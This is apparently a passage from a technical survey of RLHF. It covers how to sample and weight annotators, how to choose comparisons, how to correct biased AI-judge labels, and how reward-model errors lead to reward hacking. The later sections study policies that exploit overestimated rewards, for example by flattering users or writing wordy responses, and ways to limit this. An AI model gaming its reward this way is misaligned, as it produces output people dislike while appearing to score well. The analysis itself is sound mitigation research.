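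Tracking what annotators read might also help explain slow answers. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse movements to record which parts of each response people read, skipped or reread. The paper suggests that these records could help separate differences of opinion from low confidence and careless work. In its data, however, annotators who read less of a response were no more likely to disagree with others.

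## Which people and which comparisons to sample

Repeats, abstentions and response times help explain why annotators disagree, but only for the people who answered and the pairs they saw. Collecting preference data therefore requires choosing which people to sample, a problem studied in survey research, and which comparisons to show them, a problem studied in the theory of experimental design.

### Target population and sampling frame

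In a survey, the target population is the group that the results should describe. The sampling frame is the list or pool the researcher can draw people from, such as the members of an online panel. A frame that omits or underrepresents some kinds of people causes coverage error, which a larger sample from the same frame does not reduce. For example, people aged 60 and over make up 19.96% of South Korea's population but 11.47% of the online respondents surveyed for *KorNAT* (2024), a benchmark of Korean social values.

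The target population for a chatbot could be its current users, a country's adults or everyone the chatbot might affect. These groups differ because AI use rises with education and falls with age. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) therefore weights its sample of AI users to match the estimated population of AI users. Weighting it to match all adults would have biased the sample toward users who resemble non-users. A developer who wants the views of non-users has to recruit non-users.

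Representing the whole world is harder still because no complete sampling frame exists for its population, as Hadfield and Konya (2026) point out in *The Global Representativeness Index*. Their index is 1 − ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|, where pᵢ is group i's share of the sample and qᵢ its share of the population, so a perfect match scores 1. They applied it to seven waves of Global Dialogues, a survey about AI with roughly 1,000 people per wave. The average score was 0.99 for gender but 0.34 for combinations of country, gender and age. Even an ideal sample of 1,000 would score only 0.79 on those combinations, because there are 2,699 of them.

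### PRISM

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) examined how much the choice of people matters. They recruited 1,500 participants in late 2023 through Prolific, an online panel. Their British and American samples roughly matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate country studies, with quotas that gave each region of the world a similar number of participants.

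Kirk and colleagues asked each participant to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses.

In the dataset that Kirk and colleagues analyzed, the choice of participants affected which questions were asked. Older participants asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked more about abortion than people from any other region. Of the associations they tested between identity and topic, 11% were significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

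The sample also affected which models did best. LLaMA 7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. But rankings from random samples of 100 people also varied a lot, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a sample of Americans choose one model for everyone. Larger representative samples tended to choose models that the population rated more highly. Samples of 100 white people did better for the population as a whole than representative samples of 100, but worse for people who were not white. No sample could have found a model that suited most people, because participants chose even the most popular model only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others.

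PRISM is still far from representative of the world's population. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that it skews towards white, Western and educated people and includes only English speakers. Even the census-matched samples consist of people who had joined a panel rather than people selected at random.

### Weighting the sample

Post-stratification corrects for known imbalances by giving each person the weight

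w = share of their group in the population / share of their group in the sample.

Suppose 800 annotators come from group 1 and 200 from group 2, but each group makes up half the population. Dividing each group's population share by its sample share gives a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for each annotator in group 1 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for each in group 2, so each group has a total weight of 500. If 70% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 choose response A over B, A wins 60% of the unweighted vote but only 45% of the weighted vote. The fitted reward difference changes from 0.41 in favour of A to 0.20 in favour of B. To apply these weights when fitting a reward model, the developer multiplies each comparison's log-likelihood by the annotator's weight.

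The cost is a loss of precision, which statisticians express as an effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w² = 1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 640.

The weighted sample is about as precise as 640 annotators split evenly between the groups. For a share near one half, the margin of error grows from 3.1 to 3.9 percentage points. Precision falls quickly as one group becomes scarcer. With 950 people from group 1 and 50 from group 2, the effective sample size is 190, because half the estimate depends on 50 people.

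In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested a version of post-stratification that copies labels from under-represented groups. They simulated a population in which half the people were more likely than the other half to call a tweet offensive. The unrepresentative training data had six labels per tweet from the less sensitive group and three from the more sensitive one. Copying those three labels made the model's predicted probabilities about as accurate as training on a representative sample did.

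Accuracy on yes-or-no predictions hardly differed between the datasets, so a developer who checked only how often a reward model picked the right response could miss the bias. The bias would still matter, because the predicted probability determines the size of the reward difference. The method did not help with hate speech, which was rare in the data. Copying labels also adds no information. The 12 labels per tweet after copying carry about as much information as eight independent ones, so a standard error that counts all 12 will be too small.

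### What weighting cannot fix

Weighting cannot represent a group with nobody in the sample, such as people who speak no English in PRISM. It also assumes that the sampled members of each group resemble the rest. A 65-year-old who labels data online may want different things from a chatbot than other 65-year-olds do. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) cites a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the bias, and explains that weighting does not address differences within groups.

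Demographic weighting has a serious limitation for preference data, because demographic traits predicted little of the variation in ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms. If people differ mainly in values that nobody measured, demographic weights will reduce the effective sample size without removing much bias. Asking raters about those values would help, but the developer would also need to know how common the values are in the population.

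Weighting also doesn't stop the pooled model from following the Borda rule. In the student grant example, the model gives a lower reward to the answer that mentions the grant, even when the sample is perfectly representative.

### Three roles for annotators

Whether a sample should represent the public depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community prefers. Or they may have authority, meaning that their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers disagree with it.

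| Role | Whom to sample | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who reproduce the designers' choices | As noise, checked against the designers' own labels |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Mostly as noise, so a majority vote may be enough |
| Evidence about a community's preferences | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | As part of the result, so keep the shares |
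| Authority | A random, representative sample | By a rule that people can accept as fair |

Coyne's main example of extension is OpenAI's work on InstructGPT. The researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and generally preferred annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. In that case, an unrepresentative sample is not a defect. Coyne classifies Anthropic's work on HH-RLHF as evidence. Its researchers let the annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not screen them for agreement.

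When people's judgments are used as evidence about facts, the sample may need to be diverse rather than proportionally representative. If only some groups can recognise a particular harm, the developer needs enough people from each of those groups, however small their share of the population.

Coyne argues that extension and authority are incompatible, because removing annotators who disagree with the designers destroys the independence that authority depends on. If a company screened annotators this way and then described its model as reflecting public preferences, it would appear to share responsibility with the public while keeping it for itself. Authority is also the hardest role to establish, because it requires random selection and a commitment by the designers to accept the result. Even PRISM falls short of random selection, since its participants chose to join an online panel. A representative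 sample may also include people with no opinion on the question, so the validity checks that Ghafouri and colleagues propose are still necessary.

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing a role for each. For the question about South Africa's president, a developer could ask well-informed people which answer is correct and ask a representative sample which tone they prefer. This is more practical than looking for one ideal group of annotators, although someone still has to decide how much weight to give accuracy and tone.

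### Informative comparisons

The second sampling problem is choosing which pairs to show. A comparison with feature difference Δ contributes p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ to the Fisher information. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when both options are equally likely to be preferred, but for a given p, a larger feature difference gives more information about the weights, so the best comparison balances the two.

Suppose politeness is the only feature and its weight is 1. A comparison then contributes Δ²p(1 − p), which is 0.20 when the responses differ by one unit of politeness, 0.42 when they differ by two and 0.17 when they differ by five. The contribution peaks at about 2.4 units, where 92% of annotators choose the politer response, and then falls because the answer is too predictable.

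With several features, the developer must summarize the information matrix I in one number. D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of I, which minimizes the volume of the confidence region for the weights. Shen and colleagues also describe A-optimal design, which minimizes the trace of I⁻¹, which is the sum of the variances of the estimated weights.

For example, suppose 100 close comparisons each vary either politeness or length by one unit, and each adds 0.25 to the information about that feature's weight. With fifty of each, the determinant of the information matrix is 12.5 × 12.5 = 156.25. With ninety of one and ten of the other, it is 22.5 × 2.5 = 56.25, and the confidence region for the two weights has 1.67 times the area. If all 100 vary politeness, the determinant is zero, because the comparisons give no information about the weight on length.

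The best design depends on the weights η, which the developer is trying to learn. Some methods avoid this problem by leaving out the factor p(1 − p). *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024) uses optimal design to choose which lists of answers people should rank, and *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) proves that its design is optimal in the worst case. According to *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024), both rely on a linear approximation that omits this factor. In the politeness example, the approximation would favour a comparison with a difference of five units over one with a difference of two, although the five-unit comparison is less than half as informative.

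Learning the reward precisely may also be the wrong goal. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes that most earlier designs aim to learn preferences or rewards. If a policy will never produce rude responses, knowing precisely how much people dislike them is of little use.

### Choosing annotators and comparisons together

Liu and colleagues choose the annotator as well as the comparison, using the reliability model in which annotator j has a parameter β for each type of prompt. After a small initial sample, their method repeats four steps:

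1. Use the current estimate of η to calculate how much each possible combination of comparison and annotator would increase the determinant of I.
2. Select the combination with the largest increase.
3. Ask that annotator to make that comparison.
4. Update the estimate of η.

Adding a comparison multiplies the determinant of the information matrix I by 1 + β²p(1 − p)·ΔᵀI⁻¹Δ, where p = σ(βη·Δ) and ΔᵀI⁻¹Δ is the current variance of the estimated reward difference. The method therefore favors pairs whose reward difference is uncertain and annotators whose answers would reveal a lot about it.

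Liu and colleagues prove that the most reliable annotator is not always the most informative. For a pair with a reward difference of 3, an annotator with β = 2 contributes 0.010 of information about the difference, and one with β = 0.5 contributes 0.037. The β = 2 annotator almost always picks the better response, which reveals little about how much better it is. The β = 0.5 annotator picks the worse response more often, and how often they do so depends on the size of the difference.

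The paper concludes that developers should ask people other than lawyers to compare legal answers. The theorem only weakly supports this, because the extra information comes entirely from a known error rate and not from a different perspective.

The method was tested in a simulation with five features, 20 annotators and 1,000 labels, and on PRISM with 5,000 labels. For PRISM, each fitted reward model was used to choose among the responses to a prompt, and the choice was judged by the rating that a participant had given that response.

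| What the method selects | Simulation: error in the weights | PRISM: average rating out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and annotators | 1.25 | 69.7 |
| Annotators only | 2.16 | 69.3 |
| Comparisons only | 1.48 | 68.4 |
| Comparisons only, linear approximation | 1.84 | 68.8 |
| Nothing (random) | 3.30 | 68.7 |

The method clearly beat random selection in the simulation, but its error was about as large as the true weights, which had a length of only 1.12. On PRISM, it beat random selection by one point, and by half a point when it chose comparisons in batches of 100 instead of 50. Selecting only the comparisons did slightly worse than random selection.

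The gains were larger on an outside test. On the easy AlpacaEval pairs in RewardBench, the reward model picked the better response 90.6% of the time, compared with 79.0% after random selection. But the method needs reliability estimates before it starts, and these also require labels. For PRISM, Liu and colleagues set every annotator group's reliability to 1 on the first topic. This fixes the scale, but it also assumes that all groups are equally reliable on that topic.

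### Information or representativeness

Choosing the most informative annotators does no harm if everyone shares one reward, since all their answers depend on the same weights, but if people have different preferences, this choice changes whose preferences the model learns. In the earlier example of accuracy and politeness, the model estimated a consistent minority's reliability as zero. The Fisher information from their answers would then also be zero, so an adaptive method would stop asking them and collect no evidence that could correct the mistake.

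The choice of comparisons can also change the estimand, because the Borda counts behind a pooled reward depend on which responses people see. Spreading comparisons across the feature space does not make the annotators representative, although *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* presents its method as a step towards data that represent human preferences.

A developer could set a quota of labels for each group and choose informative comparisons within the quotas, or select annotators at random with unequal probabilities and weight each label by the inverse of its probability. Weighting can reduce the effective sample size. If a method takes 90% of 1,000 labels from one of two equally large groups, the effective sample after weighting is 360, so its labels would have to be about 2.8 times as informative as those from a balanced sample to make up for the loss. Weighting cannot correct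 the imbalance if a method always picks the highest-scoring annotator, because everyone else has no chance of selection.

### Standard errors under adaptive collection

The usual standard errors assume independent comparisons, but in adaptive collection, earlier answers determine which question comes next. This can also bias simple averages. Suppose people are evenly split on every pair. The developer asks one person about each pair and asks a second person only if the first chose response A. Half the pairs end with no votes for A, a quarter with one vote out of two, and a quarter with two out of two. The average share for A across pairs is 37.5%, although the true share is 50%. Pooling all the labels gives the right answer here, because A gets an average of 0.75 votes out of 1.5 per pair.

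Maximum likelihood can also work with adaptive data if the model is right. Liu and colleagues prove that their method's estimates are still asymptotically normal, so a developer can use the ordinary formula in large samples. However, the proof assumes that all annotators share a linear reward and that their reliabilities are known.

If the model is wrong, the fitted reward depends on which comparisons are in the data, so two developers who start from the same population but use different selection rules could get narrow confidence intervals around different values. In their later survey, Liu and colleagues describe valid inference as a largely open problem when data are collected adaptively and annotators differ. A developer could at least set aside some randomly chosen annotators and pairs as an independent check.

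### Many AI labels and a few human ones

An AI comparison costs a small fraction of what a human one does, so a developer may want thousands of AI labels and only a few hundred human ones. Simply mixing them does not work, because the human labels have hardly any effect. Suppose an AI judge picks the longer response in 68% of 10,000 pairs. On 500 other pairs, the judge picks the longer response 70% of the time and people pick it 55% of the time. If the developer mixes the 10,000 AI labels with the 500 human labels, the longer response still wins 67.4% of comparisons.

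Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use the human labels to estimate the judge's bias and subtract it. In the example, the bias is 70% − 55% = 15 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 68% − 15% = 53%. Their method DB-DPO applies this idea to the DPO loss:

corrected loss = average loss on AI labels − average of w × (loss with AI label − loss with human label).

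The second average is over the pairs that people labelled, which the judge must also label. The weight w adjusts for differences between the two sets of responses. If one kind of response is twice as common in the AI-labelled data as in the human-labelled data, a pair of such responses gets a weight of 4.

The correction works under two main conditions. Both datasets must use the same distribution of prompts, and any response that can appear in the AI-labelled data must also have some chance of appearing in the human-labelled data. If people never compared responses containing code, for example, their labels contain no direct evidence about the judge's bias on code. The method corrects the judge only towards the people who supplied the human labels, so the corrected labels won't represent the target population if those people don't.

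The AI labels improve the estimate only if the judge agrees with people often enough. With 500 human labels alone, the estimate of 55% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. If the judge disagrees with people on 15% of pairs, always in favour of the longer response, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.7 points. If the judge instead disagrees on 35% of pairs, favouring the longer response in 25% and the shorter in 10%, the bias is the same but the standard error rises to 2.6 points, and the developer would do better to ignore the judge.

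Xia and colleagues' judges agreed with the trusted labels only 63% to 67% of the time, but the method still did better than training with the uncorrected mixture. For summarization, the table shows how often Claude Haiku 5.5 preferred the trained policy's summaries to the reference summaries.

| Share of trusted labels | DPO on the mixture | DB-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.1% | 69.5% |
| 10% | 67.9% | 73.4% |
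| 20% | 71.8% | 74.6% |
| 30% | 72.5% | 76.3% |

Training on trusted labels for every pair gave 81.6%. However, the trusted labels also came from Claude Haiku 5.5, which stood in for human annotators, so the experiment corrected one language model towards another. When a different model judged the summaries, the gain at 5% was only 0.4 points. These comparisons do not show whether DB-DPO beats training on the small trusted set alone.

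A developer might save more by asking people about the pairs on which the judge is least reliable. The developer would need to select pairs with known probabilities and account for those probabilities in the weights, because a sample of only the judge's hardest cases would overstate its bias or error on the rest. Xia and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work, and their theory assumes independent human comparisons.

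## How reward errors affect the trained policy

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, which is averaged over responses like those already in the dataset. Policy training, however, searches for responses with high scores, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overestimates it. Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model with small average errors can therefore still lead to a bad policy. Such a policy typically produces repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated responses that score well but that people dislike, a problem known as reward hacking.

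### Selecting overestimated responses

Suppose a policy generates 64 equally good responses to a prompt, and the reward model scores them with independent normal errors with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. The highest of 64 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.34, so the top score is too high by an average of 0.5 × 2.34, or about 1.2. With 1,000 responses, it is too high by about 1.6.

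No harm results in this case, because every response is equally good. If the responses differ in quality, selection brings a real gain as well as an illusory one. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the average overestimate of the top-scoring candidate as

(1 − h²) · s · κ,

where s is the standard deviation of the scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws. If true quality also has a standard deviation of 0.5, then h² is one half and s is 0.71. The top score is 1.66 above the average, and half of that is real.

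Selecting the highest-scoring response does harm when the reward model is much less accurate about some kinds of response than others. Suppose 32 of 64 responses have a true reward of 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, while the other 32 have a true reward of −0.5 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.8. The best score averages about 0.4 in the better group and about 1.2 in the worse group, so the highest-scoring response will usually come from the worse group.

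In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove that if the errors are no more prone to extremes than normal errors with variance v, the top score among K responses is too high by at most √(2v log K) on average, apart from any constant shared by all responses to the prompt. For 64 responses and v = 0.25, the limit is 1.44, not far above the actual 1.2. Because the limit depends on the logarithm of K, the overestimate can grow only slowly as K increases. However, the theorem requires the condition on the errors to hold for the responses being searched, which is doubtful once training has changed the policy.

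### Responses that are rare in the data

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the reference policy's responses contains a flourish that the reward model overvalues by 1 unit, and all responses are otherwise equally good. About 0.2% of randomly chosen pairs include such a response, so errors on those pairs would hardly affect held-out accuracy. But the optimal policy multiplies the odds of these responses by exp(1/τ), which raises their share to 0.27% when τ = 1 and to 96% when τ = 0.1.

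*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves that the same thing can happen outside language models. It constructs a model that can be as accurate as desired on randomized historical data, yet recommends a treatment with no benefit. Testing the model on separate data of the same kind does not help, because the model is wrong about the treatment it recommends.

The evidence from language models is experimental. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao cite a 2022 finding by Gao and co-workers that the true reward first rises and then falls as training against a learned reward continues. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which presents a widely used test of reward models, used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train policies with a range of reward models. Policies trained with reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark were about equally good. Policy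 performance dropped sharply when the reward model had a different base model from the policy or had learned from a different set of prompts, even if its benchmark score was high.

One improvement is to measure the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses, which Razin and colleagues report separately from its accuracy on responses in the preference dataset. But they use responses from the policy before training, so their measurement cannot detect errors on responses that only the trained policy would produce.

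### A good estimate and a bad policy

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that maximum likelihood can estimate a reward well while the policy chosen from it fails. They assume that the Bradley-Terry model is true and that the reward is linear in d fixed features. If η* is the true list of weights and η̂ the estimate, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

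√((η̂ − η*)ᵀ S (η̂ − η*)) ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ))/n), where S = (1/n) Σᵢ ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ.

The left side is the typical error in the reward difference, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. It shrinks at the usual rate of n^(−1/2), but errors in directions along which few pairs differ contribute little to it.

The counterexample has four responses, A, B, C and D. To make it concrete, suppose the true reward gives flattering the user a weight of −1 and including an example a weight of 0.1. The dataset contains n − 1 comparisons of A with B, one comparison of B with C, and none that involve D.

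| Response | Flattery | Example | True reward | Estimate if B beats C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| B | Yes | No | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| C | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| D | No | Yes | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The comparisons of A with B determine the value of an example very precisely. The estimated value of flattery depends entirely on the single comparison of B with C, which B wins with probability σ(−1), or about 27%. If B wins, maximum likelihood raises that estimate as far as it can, and only a limit on the size of the weights keeps it at about 1.36. A policy that maximizes the estimated reward then chooses A, which is worse than D by one unit.

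With 10,000 comparisons, the error of 2.36 in the weight on flattery adds only 0.024 to the typical error on the dataset. More comparisons of A with B reduce this added error further but leave the policy just as bad. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons, and in large samples it is about 0.27.

### Coverage and pessimism

Their remedy is to judge each policy by the lowest value it could plausibly have. If φ(π) is the average feature list of a policy's responses and v is the feature list of some point of comparison, the pessimistic value is

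η̂·(φ(π) − v) − w √((φ(π) − v)ᵀ S⁻¹ (φ(π) − v)),

where w shrinks like √(d/n). A small adjustment handles cases where S has no inverse. The square root measures how poorly the data cover the difference between the policy and the point of comparison.

If C is the point of comparison in the example, the square root is about 1 for D and about 100 for A after 10,000 comparisons. Nobody compared D with anything, but the data cover it well because it differs from C in the same way that A differs from B. As n grows, D's penalty vanishes and its pessimistic value approaches 0.1. A's penalty does not vanish, because w shrinks as fast as the square root grows. As long as the plausible weights include the true ones, A's pessimistic value cannot exceed its true reward of −0.9, so the pessimistic policy gives D.

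Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times √(d/n) times the square root of a coefficient that measures how poorly the data cover the best policy. The data must therefore cover the best policy but need not cover every alternative. If the best policy is poorly covered, the pessimistic policy still does about as well as any policy that the data cover well. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case.

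The pessimistic policy's choice depends on the point of comparison. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature list in the data, which in their example belongs to B. Measured against B, the well-covered difference is between B and A, and a single comparison cannot rule out that flattery is valuable. The pessimistic policy would then always give A. The theorem still holds, because D is now poorly covered, but it no longer guarantees anything useful.

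Zhu and colleagues also see their analysis as a justification for the usual KL penalty. The penalty limits the rare flourish but not flattery. If the reference policy wrote the compared responses, it mostly writes A and B, so a policy that stays close to it continues to flatter.

These theorems require fixed features. For nonlinear rewards, their error bound contains a term that does not vanish as data accumulate. The constants also grow exponentially with the range of the rewards. Developers who train a whole network therefore need another way to estimate uncertainty.

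### Reward ensembles

An ensemble is a set of reward models that differ in their random starting points or in the sample of comparisons they learn from. To save computation, the models often share one language model and differ only in their final layers. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), this is the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. The average of the models' scores serves as the reward, and their standard deviation measures the uncertainty.

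*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine the scores: use their average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of their variance. Suppose five models give one response scores of 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, and give another 3.5, 1.0, 3.0, 1.5 and 3.0. The second response has the higher average, 2.4 against 2.0, but the first has the higher minimum, 1.9 against 1.0. The first also scores higher under the third method with a multiple of one.

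Averaging reward models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If their errors have an average correlation of ρ, averaging J models reduces error variance as much as averaging J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) models with independent errors. The same formula applies to raters who share working conditions.

In the example of 64 equally good responses, five models with independent errors would reduce the overestimate from 1.2 to about 0.5. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the overestimate would fall only to 0.9, and even an unlimited number of such models would leave it at 0.8.

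Afrin and Shihab prove that an ensemble's scores alone cannot reveal the errors that all its models share. If every model wrongly gives long answers an extra point, the scores are the same as they would be if long answers really were better by one point. Disagreement between the models measures only the errors they do not share, which averaging already reduces.

Detecting errors shared by the whole ensemble requires an outside measure of quality. If a developer treats a stronger model's score as the truth, that model's random mistakes will look like shared errors. Afrin and Shihab show that using two outside measures with independent mistakes solves this problem. They recommend combining different kinds, such as an exact check and a language model, since two similar language models probably make similar mistakes.

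Experiments have given mixed results. Afrin and Shihab report that earlier studies found that ensembles often reduce reward hacking, especially when the models differ before reward training begins, but that all the models miss some of the same failures. Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error, and that using this uncertainty to choose comparisons did no better than choosing at random. *RewardUQ* compared methods of estimating uncertainty and found that the model's size and starting point mattered most to the quality of the estimates. Its results suggest that most earlier work would have done better to start from models already tuned for reward modelling. *RewardUQ* did not test whether better estimates lead to better policies.

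### Why an ensemble misses disagreement between people

Epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty that more data would remove, and aleatoric uncertainty is what would remain. *AERO* (2026) separates them using entropy, which measures how unpredictable a choice is and equals 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The entropy of the ensemble's average prediction is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual models' predictions is the aleatoric part, and the rest is the epistemic part.

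If every model predicts that 50% of people will choose the first response, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If half the models predict 99% and half predict 1%, the total is still 1 bit, but only 0.08 bits are aleatoric. The other 0.92 bits come from disagreement between the models, which more comparisons should resolve.

Suppose half the population always prefers formal responses and half always prefers informal ones. Every reward model trained on the pooled labels learns a probability close to 50% that a person prefers the formal response. As the data accumulate, the differences between the models' estimates fall to zero, even though people still disagree. The same happens with a split of 73 to 27.

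*Nothing to Disagree About* (2026), which studies models that predict physical movement, explains that a model cannot distinguish the effects of anything it cannot identify from its inputs from random noise. In a pooled reward model, this applies to differences between annotators, because the inputs don't identify who made each judgment. The aleatoric part of the entropy stays high when people are divided, but it is equally high when everyone is indifferent.

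An uncertainty penalty therefore does not protect against a badly chosen estimand. In the student grant example, every model in a large ensemble would assign a lower reward to the answer that mentions the grant.

Some methods try to represent people's disagreement directly. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) collects several annotations of each item, measures their spread separately from the ensemble's, and lowers the value of options where either spread is large. This assumes that reward errors are large only where uncertainty is large, which is false when everyone shares the same error. Lowering the reward of divisive responses also aggregates preferences in a particular way, since it favours responses that nobody minds over ones that some people love.

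Another approach, used in distributional preference learning, is to predict a variance for each response. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons alone do not identify these variances. For example, doubling every average reward and every standard deviation leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. It also proves that extra labels solve the problem if they record whether each response's utility exceeds each of two thresholds. Its experiments took those labels from other reward models and language models, so they don't show whether people could supply the labels reliably.

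### Separate reward models or DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, but the policy it trains implies a reward, and that reward can be wrong too. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) compare DPO with RLHF in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, assuming the Bradley-Terry model is true. Their first proofs also assume unlimited data and perfect optimization, so the only possible error is representation error, meaning the network cannot express the right answer.

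| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy express the optimal policy? | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both are optimal |
| Yes | No | RLHF, or a tie |
| No | Yes | DPO, or a tie |
| No | No | Depends on the case |

When the policy is limited but the reward model is not, RLHF has the advantage because it searches for the permitted policy with the highest value. DPO searches for the permitted policy whose implied reward best predicts the comparisons, which may be a different policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) analyses DPO as finding the closest available reward, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. When the policy is limited, DPO's result can therefore depend on the mix of pairs, even if everyone shares one reward.

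Shi and colleagues argue that policies are more likely than reward models to be limited in this way, because a policy has a harder function to learn. A reward model scores a finished response, whereas a policy must choose each word according to how good the possible continuations are, which depends on both the reward and the reference policy.

With finite samples, reward modelling can be more accurate than DPO. In one constructed task, a response has two words, and the reward for the first word depends on only k of its d features. With n samples, reward modelling can provably achieve a squared error on the order of k log(d)/n, while DPO's is at least on the order of d/n. The errors differ because the reward ignores most features, whereas the function that DPO must learn depends on nearly all of them.

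The practical size of this advantage is unclear. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that an effective reward model can rely on 4% to 8% of its features. With 4,096 features and k = 200, k log(d) is about 1,660, so the advantage is a factor of about 2.5, ignoring constants. The better rate also needs an estimator that is hard to compute with thousands of features. For a faster estimator, they prove only that the error shrinks like √(k log(d)/n). The lower bound on DPO's error applies only when n is at least on the order of d², or about 17 million comparisons. At that sample size, the upper bound on the faster estimator's error is larger than the lower bound on DPO's, so the theorem does not establish an advantage for the faster estimator.

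The experiments, which are separate from the theorems, used GPT-2 Large with another model standing in for the true reward. RLHF did better with half of the policy's layers frozen, and a version of DPO that collects new comparisons during training did better with most of the reward model frozen. With between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, a separate reward model learned preferences more accurately than DPO, and its advantage grew as the data became scarcer. These results agree with the theory but come from a small model and three runs of each experiment.

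In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) study what happens when the Bradley-Terry model is false. They measure how far preferences depart from the model by adding the log-odds of preference around each triangle of responses, squaring the sum and averaging over triangles. If people choose A over B, B over C and A over C each 73% of the time, the sum is 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.99 = 0.99, although the preferences contain no cycle.

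DPO's excess loss, compared with the best possible prediction of people's choices, is provably at most the sum of three terms. The first comes from the limits of the network and shrinks as the network grows, the second comes from the finite sample and shrinks with more data, and the third comes from the triangles and never shrinks. Under further assumptions, the triangles provably impose a minimum loss as well. A separate reward model faces the same obstacle because it also gives each response a single score.

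A small excess loss also provides only a weak guarantee about the trained policy. Wills and colleagues measure the share of response pairs for which DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, compared with the reference policy. An excess loss of 0.01 can reduce this share by up to 14 percentage points. Even if the share were 100%, the policy's responses might not improve, because both responses in a pair can become less likely while a third becomes more likely.

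That risk is greatest when the dataset leaves out responses that the trained policy might write. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, report a theorem about coverage by Song and co-workers. Unlike Zhu and colleagues, Song and co-workers count a policy as covered if it never gives a response much more probability than the process that generated the data did. DPO on a fixed dataset needs this to hold for every possible policy, while reinforcement learning needs it only for the best one. DPO's condition is unrealistic for long texts, because any particular long text is extremely rare.

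Reinforcement learning lets the developer measure and limit how far the policy has moved, because the policy generates new responses during training. But the reward model scoring those responses was still fitted to old labels. Correcting its mistakes about the new responses requires new comparisons. Developers can ask people to compare responses from the partly trained policy, then refit the reward model.
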